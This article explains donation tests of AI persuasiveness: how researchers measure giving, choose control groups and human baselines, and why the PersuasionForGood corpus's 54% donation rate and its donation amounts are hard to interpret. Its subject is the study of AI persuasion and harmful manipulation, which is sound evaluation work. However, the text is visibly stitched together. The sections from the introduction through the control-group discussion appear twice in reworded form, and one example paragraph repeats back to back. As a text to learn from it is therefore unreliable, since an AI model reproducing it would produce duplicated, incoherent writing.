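# Donation tests of AI persuasiveness and their human baselines

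## Measuring persuasion by whether people give

In a donation test of AI persuasiveness, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, talks with a person and tries to persuade them to give money to charity. Researchers then measure how much the person gave. The model is called the persuader and the person the persuadee. A human can also act as the persuader, so these tests can show whether the model persuades better or worse than people do.

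Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected a corpus of human-human dialogues that is still the usual human baseline. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared a model with professional fundraisers. In the years between, other researchers ran their own tests, with sums from 50p to £20. Comparing results across these studies is risky, because a figure like "60% donated" means little without knowing what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

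### Why count a gift and not an opinion

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, say from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a chatbot, and the researchers report the shift. This is quick and picks up small changes. But people mostly worry about persuasion because of what it leads others to do, such as vote, buy, sign or hand over money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that research in other fields has found that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond.

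An attitude scale and a count of donations could give different results. Someone may come to agree that children in war zones need help and still keep their money, which would show up as a success only on the attitude scale. Someone else may have agreed all along but never donated until asked. The conversation could hardly change their rating, so only the donation count would show a success.

Participants can also change a reported opinion for free, so someone who guesses what the researchers are hoping for can move the slider a little out of politeness. Pleasing the researchers with a donation costs money, though participants might still do it when the amount is as small as 20p.

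Researchers use charitable donations to measure persuasion partly for ethical reasons. The acts that worry people most, such as handing savings to a fraudster, are ones that no ethics board should let an experimenter bring about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives this reason for using small apparent losses as a stand-in for real harm. It also separates commitment in principle, such as willingness to sign a petition, from monetary commitment, where participants give up part of a promised bonus. A small gift to charity is a monetary commitment. It leaves the participant with less money than they would otherwise have had, but it harms nobody and costs the researchers no more than the bonus they had budgeted for. It also lets them measure an exact amount rather than only whether someone agreed, as with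 a signature.

The choice of charity is mostly practical too. Wang and colleagues picked Save the Children because it is one of the best-known charities in the world.

This convenience limits what we can infer from a donation. In the experiment with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues call a donation out of £1 consequential but low-stakes, and they leave open whether their findings would carry over to large or recurring donations. Besides, most people already approve of helping children. A persuader who wants them to act against their convictions, or seriously against their own interests, may meet resistance that a donation test doesn't measure.

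### The usual procedure

The details differ from team to team, but the sequence is much the same.

Researchers recruit participants on a website such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. In their petition and donation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, admitted UK residents aged 18 or over who were fluent in English, and excluded anyone who failed a bot check or an attention check. Participants then fill in a questionnaire, which may cover their age, politics, opinion of the charity and willingness to donate. Researchers can later use these answers to adjust for differences between participants that existed before the conversation.

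Researchers usually promise participants a bonus on top of their pay and let them give away any part of it. The bonus was £1 in the fundraiser experiment and varied at random between 50p and £4 in the first of the two petition experiments. It was £20 in a test Google ran for *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on one of its open language models. Wang and colleagues instead let the persuadee donate up to the amount paid for the task. Either way, the persuadee can keep all of the money by doing nothing.

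The persuader and persuadee talk in a typed chat. A model follows a system prompt, a standing instruction hidden from the persuadee that sets out the goal and often a strategy. A human persuader gets a briefing. Wang and colleagues, for instance, gave theirs tips on persuasion strategies with sample sentences, and told the persuadees only that they would be talking about a particular charity. Researchers also set limits on the conversation's length. Wang and colleagues required at least ten turns, whereas the fundraiser experiment allowed two to ten and let the persuadee end the conversation after the second.

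After the chat, the persuadee decides privately how much to donate. In the 2019 procedure, the persuadee typed an amount into a text box that the partner didn't see. Akbulut and colleagues let participants choose in steps of 10% of the bonus. The researchers count this final entry, whatever the persuadee said in the chat, so someone who promises a dollar and then enters zero is recorded as giving nothing.

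When the charity is real, the researchers finish by deducting the gift from the persuadee's payment and sending it to the charity. Akbulut and colleagues instead invented the non-profit organisations in their study, so participants only believed that they were giving money away, and a debriefing at the end explained the deception. To stop participants from looking the organisations up, the researchers barred them from leaving the browser window. An invented charity can work as well as a real one for measurement, provided that participants believe in it, but if many suspect that the money goes nowhere, their choices are weaker evidence of what they would do with a real gift.

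### Three measures and how they fit together

Suppose ten persuadees have £1 each. Six of them give something, 50p on average, and the other four give nothing. The charity gets £3.

The donation probability, or donation rate, is the share of persuadees who give any amount. In a group of ten persuadees who each have £1, if six give a total of £3, the donation rate is 60%. The donation share is the part of the available money that a persuadee gives, from 0 to 100%. Its mean includes those who gave nothing, so in this example it is 30%, or 30p each. The mean gift among givers excludes them, so it is £3 divided by six, or 50p.

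The mean donation share is always the product of the other two:

mean donation share = donation probability × mean gift among givers

30p = 0.6 × 50p

The donation probability is the number of givers divided by the number of persuadees, and the mean gift is the total money given divided by the number of givers. Multiplying them cancels the number of givers and leaves the money given per persuadee. If the bonus is not £1, one first has to express the gift as a fraction of the bonus.

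So one mean share can hide very different behaviour, as a few made-up groups show.

| Ten persuadees with £1 each | Donation probability | Mean donation share | Mean gift among givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six give 50p on average | 60% | 30p | 50p |
| Three give the whole £1 | 30% | 30p | £1 |
| Six give 50p on average, two more give 10p each | 80% | 32p | 40p |

Economists say that a change in how many people give is on the extensive margin, and a change in how much givers give is on the intensive margin. The mean share is the donation probability multiplied by the mean gift among givers, so the two changes do not add up to the change in the mean share. If a group goes from 40% giving 40p to 60% giving 50p, the donation probability rises by 20 percentage points and the mean gift by 10p, while the mean share rises by 14p, from 16p to 30p.

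The last row of the table adds two reluctant people to the givers in the first row, each giving 10p. The charity has more money and nobody has given less, yet the mean gift among givers has dropped from 50p to 40p. This mean covers only the people who gave, and a good persuader changes who gives. It can therefore fall even when the persuader has made nobody less generous, and it can rise simply because small donors gave nothing. The donation probability and the mean donation share avoid this problem because they cover every persuadee.

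Some researchers, including Akbulut and colleagues, compare donation probabilities using an odds ratio. The odds of giving are the number of people who give divided by the number who don't. If 60% give, the odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5, and if 40% give, they are 4 to 6, or about 0.67. The ratio between these odds is easy to misread because it is 2.25, although the donation rate is only 1.5 times as high.

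### Compared with what?

Some people who receive a bonus and a chance to donate will give without any persuasion. To measure what the persuader added, researchers need a no-persuasion control group that faces the same decision after no conversation or an unrelated one. The persuasive effect is the outcome after persuasion minus the outcome in this control group. If persuadees give 30p on average and the control group gives 20p, the persuasive effect is 10p.

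Control groups differ between studies. For *Gemma 2*, participants in the control group said how much they wanted to donate without talking to the chatbot first. In the fundraiser experiment and the petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. I think most experimenters would consider the neutral chat more careful, because it also exposes the control group to any goodwill or tiredness that comes from talking to an AI before deciding.

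## Measuring persuasion by whether people give

In a donation test of AI persuasiveness, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, talks with a person and tries to get them to give money to charity. Researchers then measure how much the person gives. Whoever tries to persuade is called the persuader, and the person deciding whether to give is the persuadee. A human can also be the persuader, so these experiments can show whether the model is more or less persuasive than people are.

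In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected a corpus of human-human dialogues that is still the usual human baseline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared a model with professional fundraisers. In the years between, other researchers ran tests with sums of money from 50p to £20. Comparing results across these studies is risky, because a figure like "60% donated" means little unless one knows what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

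### Why count a gift and not an opinion

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, say from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot, then rate the statement again, and researchers report the shift. This method is quick and picks up small changes, but people mostly worry about persuasion because of what it leads others to do, such as vote, buy, sign or give money. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) point out that research in other fields has found that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond.

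A conversation can change someone's attitude without leading them to donate, or lead them to donate without changing their attitude. Someone may come to agree that children in war zones need help and still keep their money. An attitude scale would show a success, but a count of donations would not. Someone else may have agreed all along but never given a penny until somebody asked. The conversation could hardly move their rating, so only the count of donations would show its effect.

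Changing a reported opinion is also free, so a participant who guesses what the researchers are hoping for can move the slider a little out of politeness. Donating to please them costs money, though a sum as small as 20p may not deter everyone.

Researchers use charitable donations to measure persuasion partly for ethical reasons. No experimenter should bring about the acts that worry people most, such as handing savings to a fraudster. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses small apparent losses as a stand-in for real harm. It also separates commitment in principle, such as willingness to sign a petition, from monetary commitment, where participants give up part of a promised bonus. A small gift to charity is a monetary commitment. The participant ends up with less money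 than they would otherwise have had, but nobody suffers, and the researchers spend no more than the bonus they had budgeted for. Donations also give researchers an exact amount to measure, rather than the yes or no of a signature.

The choice of charity is mostly practical too. Wang and colleagues picked Save the Children because it is one of the best-known charities in the world.

Donations are a convenient measure of persuasion, but a limited one. In the experiment with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues call a donation out of £1 consequential but low-stakes, and leave open whether their findings would carry over to large or recurring donations. Most people also approve of helping children before anyone tries to persuade them. They may resist being persuaded to act against their convictions, or seriously against their own interests, in ways that a donation test doesn't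 measure.

### The usual procedure

The details differ from team to team, but the sequence is much the same.

Researchers recruit participants on a website such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. In their experiments on petitions and donations, Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, admitted adult UK residents who were fluent in English, and excluded anyone who failed a bot check or an attention check. Participants then fill in a questionnaire, which may cover their age, their politics, their opinion of the charity and how willing they are to donate. Researchers can later use these answers to adjust for differences between participants that existed before the conversation.

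The donation usually comes from a bonus that the researchers promise on top of the participant's pay, and the participant can give away any part of it. The bonus was £1 in the fundraiser experiment, and in the first of the two petition experiments it varied at random between 50p and £4. It was £20 in a test reported in *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on one of Google's open language models. Wang and colleagues instead capped the donation at the payment for the task itself. In either case, the persuadee can keep all of the money.

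The conversation is a typed chat. Researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction hidden from the persuadee that sets out the goal and often a strategy for reaching it. Human persuaders get a briefing. Wang and colleagues gave theirs tips on persuasion strategies with sample sentences, while the persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a particular charity. Researchers also set limits on the conversation's length. The 2019 dialogues had to last at least ten turns. In the fundraiser experiment, a conversation could last from two to ten turns, and the persuadee could end it after the second.

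After the chat, the persuadee decides privately how much to donate. In the 2019 procedure, the persuadee typed an amount into a text box, out of the partner's sight. Akbulut and colleagues let participants choose in steps of 10% of the bonus. The researchers count only this final entry, so a persuadee who promises a dollar in the chat and then enters zero is counted as giving nothing.

Finally, if the charity is real, the researchers deduct the gift from the persuadee's payment and send it to the charity. Akbulut and colleagues instead invented the non-profit organisations in their study, so participants only believed that they were giving money away, and the researchers debriefed them at the end of the session. They also barred participants from leaving the browser window, to keep them from looking the organisations up. A fictional donation can measure persuasion as well as a real one, provided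 that participants believe it is real. If many of them suspect that the money goes nowhere, their choices are a poor guide to what they would do with a real gift.

### Three measures and how they fit together

Suppose ten persuadees have £1 each. Six of them give something, 50p on average, and the other four give nothing. The charity gets £3.

Suppose ten persuadees have £1 each, and six of them give £3 in total. The donation probability, or donation rate, is the share of persuadees who give anything, which is 60% here. The donation share is the part of the available money that a persuadee gives, from 0 to 100%. Its mean includes people who gave nothing, so it is 30% here, or 30p each. The mean gift among givers excludes those people, so it is £3 divided by six, or 50p.

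The mean donation share is always the product of the other two:

mean donation share = donation probability × mean gift among givers

30p = 0.6 × 50p

The donation probability is the number of givers divided by the number of persuadees, and the mean gift is the money donated divided by the number of givers. Multiplying them cancels the number of givers and leaves the money donated divided by the number of persuadees. If the bonus is not £1, one has to express the gift as a fraction of the bonus before multiplying.

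So one mean share can hide very different behaviour, as a few made-up groups show.

| Ten persuadees with £1 each | Donation probability | Mean donation share | Mean gift among givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six give 50p on average | 60% | 30p | 50p |
| Three give the whole £1 | 30% | 30p | £1 |
| Six give 50p on average, two more give 10p each | 80% | 32p | 40p |

The extensive margin is how many people give, and the intensive margin is how much the givers give. The mean share is the proportion who give multiplied by the mean gift among givers, so changes on the two margins do not add up to the change in the mean share. If a group goes from 40% giving 40p to 60% giving 50p, the donation probability rises by 20 percentage points and the mean gift by 10p, while the mean share rises by 14p, from 16p to 30p.

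The mean gift among givers can mislead, as the last row of the table shows. Compared with the first row, two reluctant people have joined in with 10p each. The charity has more money and nobody has given less, yet the mean has dropped from 50p to 40p. This average covers only the people who gave, and a good persuader changes who gives. A fall therefore doesn't prove that the persuader made anyone less generous, and the average can rise just because small donors gave nothing. The donation probability and the mean donation share avoid this problem because both cover every persuadee.

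Some researchers, including Akbulut and colleagues, report the donation probability as an odds ratio. The odds of giving are the number of people who give divided by the number who don't. If 60% of one group gives and 40% of another does, the odds are 1.5 (6 to 4) and about 0.67 (4 to 6). The odds ratio is 2.25, which is easy to misread as 2.25 times as many donors when there are only 1.5 times as many.

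### Compared with what?

Some people who are offered a bonus and the chance to donate from it will give without any persuasion. To measure what the persuader added, researchers need a no-persuasion control, which is a group that faces the same decision after no conversation or an unrelated one. The persuasive effect is the outcome after persuasion minus the outcome in this control group. If people give 30p on average after persuasion and 20p in the control group, the persuasive effect is 10p.

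In the test in *Gemma 2*, the control group said how much they wanted to donate without talking to the chatbot first. In the fundraiser and petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The neutral chat is the more careful choice because any goodwill or tiredness from chatting can then affect both groups' decisions. Akbulut and colleagues had their comparison group read information cards that deliberately favoured one side, as the model did. The difference between their groups therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and it would probably have been larger if the comparison group had read nothing.

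Comparing a model with a control group can show whether it made a difference. To learn whether a person would have made a bigger one, researchers also need a human baseline, which is the result human persuaders achieve. The baseline can't replace the control group, because a model might match human persuaders in a setting where neither has any effect.

The control group also affects how one can compare a model with a human. Suppose persuadees give 30p after talking with the model, 25p after talking with a human, and 20p in the control group. Subtracting the control group's 20p from both amounts leaves the model's lead at 5p but changes the ratio. The model brings in 1.2 times as much money as the human, but its persuasive effect is twice as large (10p against 5p), so the same result can also be reported, accurately but more dramatically, as "twice as persuasive".

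Researchers can save money and effort by using a historical baseline, which takes the human results from an earlier study or corpus, most often the 2019 one. They then don't have to hire, brief or schedule human persuaders. They run only the model, on new persuadees, and compare the donations with what people gave when humans did the asking years before. But much else may have changed besides the persuader, such as the recruitment site, the pay, the size of the bonus, the wording of the donation question and the kind of person who signs up. If the new persuadees give more, the model may be better at asking, or they may be more generous, or the bonus may feel more like free money to them.

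A concurrent baseline comes from human persuaders in the same experiment as the model. Both work over the same period, with the same charity and the same bonus, and each persuadee is randomly assigned to a human or the model. In the fundraiser experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had the humans online at the same time as the model, and their software randomly assigned each persuadee on arrival without telling them whether their partner was human.

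Random assignment places each persuadee in a group by chance, so people who are generous, short of money or in a bad mood end up in each group in roughly equal proportions, even if the researchers don't know who they are. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that were recorded, but random assignment also balances the unrecorded ones, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the groups grow. If the groups differ in giving by too much to attribute to chance, the difference must come from what happened after assignment.

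Wang and colleagues also used random assignment, but to choose the persuader in each pair. This broke any link between a persuader's strategies and the persuadee's character, but it doesn't make their persuadees resemble the people who talk to a chatbot in another team's experiment years later.

Even a concurrent human baseline has limits. People can drop out after random assignment, and if more of them leave one group than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable. Participants may also have to wait for a human persuader to be free, but not for a model. And a model that beats the baseline has only been shown to be more persuasive than the particular people in it, who may be bored crowd workers or professional fundraisers.

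### Why developers and governments want the number

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four specific risks to assess, and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour as well as beliefs. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to evaluations with internal validity (the result holds within the experiment), external validity (it carries over to the world outside) and reproducibility. A donation test with random assignment does well on internal validity, but external validity is harder to claim because the gift is only £1 and the researchers are paying the donor for their attention.

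Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a provisional threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. A developer with such a threshold needs a way to measure how close a model is to it. The British government funds such measurements through its AI Security Institute, which supported the fundraiser experiment and employs several of the researchers.

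OpenAI is less convinced that testing before release is the right approach. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it removed persuasion from its main process for tracking severe risks and left the matter to rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI listed harmful manipulation again in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. But it calls its approach there exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluating models beforehand.

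## PersuasionForGood, the human-human donation corpus

Wang and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that could persuade people to do good and fit its arguments to the person it was talking to. They needed examples of people persuading each other and some information about who those people were, so they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk hold 1,017 typed conversations in which one worker tried to get another to donate to Save the Children. They released the conversations as the PersuasionForGood corpus, which they did not set out to make as a benchmark for language models.

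The persuadee gave something in 54% of the conversations, and this is the human figure that a chatbot usually has to beat. Most of the problems with using it as a baseline arise because the corpus lacks a control group and a clean record of payments, which matter less for training data.

### How the team collected the conversations

Each worker first answered 62 questions about personality and values. Twenty-five covered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Another 23 covered moral foundations, meaning how much weight a person gives to concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The rest covered values such as benevolence and tradition, and whether the person makes decisions rationally or by intuition. The team turned the answers into 23 scores per worker.

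The team then randomly chose one worker in each pair to be the persuader. After the persuader had read the tips on strategy, the two talked for at least ten turns, and the team encouraged them to continue until they reached an agreement. Both workers then privately entered how much they intended to donate, up to the payment for the task. In a second survey, they gave their age, income and other background information.

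After two months the team had these results:

| | Persuaders | Persuadees |
|---|---|---|
| Gave something | 424 (42%) | 545 (54%) |
| Gave nothing | 593 (58%) | 472 (46%) |
| Average words per message | 23 | 16 |

The average donation was $0.35. If that average includes persuadees who gave nothing, those who donated gave an average of about $0.65 ($0.35 divided by 0.536, the share who donated).

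The 1,017 conversations had 2,034 places but only 1,285 participants, so many workers took part more than once. The 54% donation rate is therefore a share of conversations, not of people, and someone who always donates, or never does, may be counted several times. Outsiders can't recount the donations by person because the released data has no worker identifiers, as Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) point out in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*.

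### One conversation

In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the persuader first asks the other worker, the persuadee, whether they are interested in protecting children's rights, and the persuadee says yes. The persuader introduces Save the Children, and the persuadee asks whether this is the group that used to let people "sponsor" a child. The persuader sends a link to the charity's website and writes about Syria, where violence had reportedly killed or injured 1,000 children in the first two months of 2018. The persuadee says they can't imagine growing up in a war zone.

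Then the persuadee asks whether the persuader works for the charity. The persuader doesn't, but plans to donate some of the pay from this task, and explains that the research team will pass the money on. The persuadee asks whether the donation comes out of their reward, and the persuader confirms that it does. When the persuader asks for a small percentage, the persuadee offers to match whatever the persuader gives. The persuader answers that if the persuadee gives the full 30 cents, it would be wrong for the persuader to give less. The persuadee then mentions running a small charity in the Philippines with their husband, and the two agree to give 30 cents each, which the persuadee thinks will buy a lot of rice or bandages.

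This counts as a success, but it is hard to say how much the persuader caused it. The persuadee was sympathetic from the first reply and already ran a charity. The persuader's contribution was partly money, since the persuadee offered to match a gift, and a persuader with nothing to give could not have made that deal.

### The ten strategies

To identify the persuaders' strategies, four research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence. They practised on small batches, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme until they agreed well enough. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was above 0.70 for every category. The scheme has seven appeals, which try to change the persuadee's mind, and three kinds of inquiry, which are questions meant to build rapport and help the persuader choose better appeals.

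| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record, ratings or website | 779 |
| Donation information | Explains how donating works and how much one can give | 362 |
| Logical appeal | Argues that the gift will make a concrete difference | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a story, or tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt | 237 |
| Self-modeling | Announces a donation of their own | 150 |
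| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a small gift first and a larger one later | 134 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | 91 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks what the persuadee thinks of the charity or wants to know | 180 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee has heard of the charity | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's life, such as past donations or children | 151 |

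The other 1,737 of the 4,313 labelled sentences were greetings, thanks, donation requests and the like. The scheme does not count a donation request as a strategy, because the task required every persuader to make one.

Credibility appeals make up 30% of the sentences that use a persuasion strategy, and they tend to come early. Logical and emotional appeals are most common in the middle, and donation information is most common towards the end. The typical persuader introduced the charity, gave reasons to care about it and then explained how to donate. This order is unsurprising, since the persuaders had just read a page of tips.

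Some of the labels are used more loosely than their definitions suggest. Foot-in-the-door normally means making a small request first, so that the person is more likely to agree to a bigger one. But the example sentences Wang and colleagues give for it are only about how much good a small gift can do. In the conversation about Syria, the assistants gave this label to a similar remark, made after the persuadee had already offered to match the gift. The team's strategy classifier also mislabelled some foot-in-the-door sentences as logical appeals. Overall, it labelled about 75% of sentences correctly.

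### Which strategies and which people went with giving

Wang and colleagues then tested whether any of the ten strategies predicted a donation. Because a few people gave much more than the rest, they looked only at whether each persuadee gave, not how much. They kept only each worker's first completed task, which left 252 persuadees from the 300 labelled conversations.

Donation information was the only strategy with a statistically significant link to giving. Its coefficient in the logistic regression was 0.31, so each one-unit increase in the strategy's score multiplied the odds of giving by about 1.36. Logical and emotional appeals had coefficients close to zero. Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient than donation information (0.36), but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

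Wang and colleagues suggest that clear instructions may make donating easier. They also offer an explanation that would undermine this one, that people who already meant to give were more likely to ask how. The conversation about Syria fits the second explanation rather well, since the persuadee asked where the money would come from and the persuader's answer was recorded as donation information.

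Randomly assigning roles doesn't solve this problem, because the persuader still reacts to what the persuadee writes. A persuader who meets resistance may try several appeals, while one who gets an early yes can move on to the practical details. To separate cause from effect, the team would have had to randomly assign strategies to persuaders.

The result may also be due to chance. Petrova and colleagues, who later had language models label the whole corpus, note that the original analysis did not correct for testing ten strategies at once. Even if none of the strategies had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

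Donating was more strongly linked to the persuadees' own characteristics, which Wang and colleagues analysed using all 1,017 conversations. Older people were more likely to give, with a coefficient of 0.02. If the unit is a year of age, someone 20 years older had about 1.5 times the odds of giving. Each additional point on the agreeableness scale was associated with 1.8 times the odds, and each additional point on the moral foundation of care with about 1.5 times. Benevolence and a rational decision style had weaker positive links. Income, sex, religion and political ideology were not significantly linked to giving.

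Workers answered the personality questions before they met their partners, so the conversation can't have changed those scores. Their links to donation are therefore easier to interpret than those for strategies, though repeat participants make them look a little more certain than they are. These links also matter when the corpus is used as a historical baseline, since a later experiment may happen to recruit older or more agreeable people.

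The team also looked for strategies that work on particular kinds of people, which was the aim of the project. For example, emotional appeals were associated with more giving among extroverts, and personal questions with more giving among neurotic people. These findings are weak, because only 11 of the 130 combinations of trait and strategy in the appendix are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce six or seven. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into them.

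### Promises and gifts

The research assistants also noted whether the persuadee agreed in the chat to donate. Of the 236 who agreed, 88 then gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised and seven gave more.

Wang and colleagues report these three groups as 43%, 11% and 3%, which doesn't match their own counts, since 88 of 236 is 37% and 22 of 236 is 9%. A total of about 205 would fit all three percentages. That might be the number of agreeing persuadees left after the team removed repeat participants, but the paper doesn't give that total. Either way, roughly two in five of the people who agreed to donate gave nothing.

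If the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate come from all 300 labelled conversations, 79% of persuadees agreed, but only 49% agreed and then gave anything. Judging the persuaders by the transcripts alone would therefore greatly overstate their success.

Agreeing was also the easiest way to end the conversation, since the researchers had encouraged the pair to continue until they agreed. It cost nothing, and the partner was a stranger who never saw the amount in the text box. Agreeable people were, if anything, more likely to keep their word (the result was not significant), although one might expect them to make more promises just to be polite.

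A rough count for the whole corpus is 146 conversations in which the persuadee promised a sum and then gave nothing. Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, removed these conversations when they used the corpus to train a system that estimates how well a conversation is going. The count appears in the description of one of their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. They found the conversations by searching the persuadee's messages for sums of money. This method would wrongly count a persuadee who gave nothing but mentioned giving $5 to another charity last year, and would miss one who promised "a dollar".

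Removing conversations with broken promises is reasonable when the aim is to teach a system what a successful conversation looks like. It would be a bad idea for a baseline, because everyone removed is a non-donor. Removing those 146 conversations raises the donation rate from 54% to 63% without changing the amount donated.

### Whether the money was real

Wang and colleagues say their conversations involved real incentives, but they never state in the text of the paper or its appendix that they deducted the donations from workers' pay and sent them to Save the Children. They probably did, since their sample sentences for donation information include assurances on both points, which workers repeated to each other in the chats. Several of the same researchers ran a follow-up experiment, *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), in which a chatbot gave people the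 same assurances about gifts of up to $2.

The workers' beliefs when they typed in the amount matter more for measuring persuasion. Most of them probably expected to lose the money. But the released data contains many amounts that the team could not have deducted from anyone's pay.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) reports donations ranging from $0 to $700. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) removed every conversation with a donation above $20 and had 997 left, so about 20 donations were that large. Sanders and colleagues put the permitted range at $0 to $2. They removed 266 conversations for broken promises or amounts outside that range, leaving 751. Broken promises accounted for 146 of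 the 266, so about 120 donations, more than a fifth of all recorded gifts, were above the limit.

These entries greatly raise the average. Petrova and colleagues calculated a mean donation of $2.17 from the released data, or $4.05 among those who gave, while the 2019 paper reports a mean of $0.35. A single entry of $700 adds 69 cents to the mean of 1,017 conversations, almost twice the paper's average. Wang and colleagues presumably left out the impossible amounts or reduced them to the limit before calculating their mean, but they don't describe doing so. Anyone who compares a chatbot's average donation with "the human average" from this corpus has to specify whether they mean $0.35 or $2.17.

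The simplest explanation for the large amounts is that the text box accepted any number. Some of the conversations suggest why people entered more than they were earning. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) includes one in which the persuader explains that the researchers plan to reduce the persuadee's payment and give the difference to charity. Later the persuader asks how much the persuadee will donate, and is surprised that the amount is "much more than the study is supposed to pay me". In a conversation that Zeng and colleagues print, the persuader says that one can give up to two dollars of the payment, then adds that more is always welcome. Some persuadees may have thought they were pledging their own money. Others may have entered cents, so that 50 meant half a dollar, or typed a big number because they didn't expect anyone to collect it.

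The donation limit is not quite certain. A limit of $2 fits several conversations, including one in which a worker describes a dollar as half the payout, but the pair who discussed Syria treated 30 cents as the full reward. The pay may have changed during the two months. If it did, we would need the payment for each conversation to calculate the share donated, because a $1 donation could be half of one worker's pay and more than three times another's.

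The donation rate is more reliable than the average donation, since an entry of $50 and an entry of 50 cents both count as one donor. It still depends on whether the people who entered impossible amounts were really donors. Leaving out those 120 or so conversations lowers the rate from 54% to about 47%, and counting them as zero donations lowers it to about 42%. The 42% figure is surely too low, as many of these people must have been willing to give something.

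### What the 54% measures

Every gift counts equally toward the donation rate, whatever its size. In a copy of the conversations on Hugging Face, one persuadee says money is tight and a donation will have to wait. The persuader asks whether a penny could hurt, and the persuadee agrees to give one. If that persuadee then entered one cent, the conversation counts as much toward the 54% donation rate as one that ended with a $2 gift.

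Wang and colleagues also had no control group that was asked to donate without persuasion, so nobody can calculate a persuasive effect from their data. If a request to donate to a well-known children's charity had simply appeared on the screen, perhaps 50% of these workers would have given a little, or perhaps only 20%.

The persuaders' own donations hint at how many people would have given without being persuaded. Nobody was assigned to persuade them, yet 42% donated, 12 percentage points below the rate for persuadees. Because the team assigned the roles at random, this gap is a fair estimate of how much more often people gave as persuadees than as persuaders. It doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the persuaders had read arguments for giving and spent ten turns making them, and some had promised to match their partner's gift. A control group might have donated at a lower rate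 than 42%, in which case persuasion had a larger effect than the gap suggests. The control group's rate might also have been higher, if concentrating on their task made persuaders less willing to give away their pay.

The persuaders were ordinary crowd workers with a page of tips, and the paper mentions no reward for success. Some were skilled and others were not. In one dialogue in the Hugging Face copy, the persuader began by raising money for a different organisation, called something like First Smile, and the persuadee had to point out that the task was about Save the Children. The persuadee then asked which companies worked with the charity, and the persuader knew of none. The persuadee, who had apparently looked it up, named IKEA and Disney and decided to donate anyway. If that persuadee gave, the donation counts in the corpus as one obtained by a human persuader.

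The ten-turn minimum also affects the result. Conversations averaged 10.43 turns, so most pairs seem to have stopped about as soon as they could. Some had trouble filling the time. One pair spent seven turns on the weather and where they lived before the persuader brought up the charity, and the persuadee offered 20 cents soon afterwards. The pair who had settled on a penny ended up discussing hurricane season.

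The workers in the corpus had to stay for ten turns to complete the task. Outside an experiment, a bored or annoyed persuadee can leave, so a persuader also has to keep them in the conversation. The ten-turn requirement gave a weak persuader time to recover from a bad start, but it could also wear out a persuadee who had been ready to give after the second message.

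## What the dialogue text says about who gives

Donation tests are slow and expensive because researchers have to recruit people and give them money. A cheaper method would be to score a chatbot's messages by how closely they resemble messages in the 2019 corpus that came before a donation. That works only if the text of a conversation predicts the donation. So far, researchers have found that the text weakly predicts whether someone gives and barely predicts how much.

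### Labelling every message

In the largest test, Petrova and colleagues used language models to label all 10,600 persuader messages in the corpus. The 2019 team had labelled only 300 of the 1,017 conversations. The new scheme has 41 strategies in 11 categories, and draws on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence and a 1967 list of ways to gain compliance. Nine more labels cover messages that don't try to persuade, such as greetings and logistics. Those messages made up 44% of the total.

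Three open models, Qwen3:30b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4, labelled the messages separately. Each model read a message, up to five earlier turns and the definitions, then chose a category and a strategy within it. The main results use Qwen's labels, and the other two sets of labels are a check on whether the findings depend on the choice of model.

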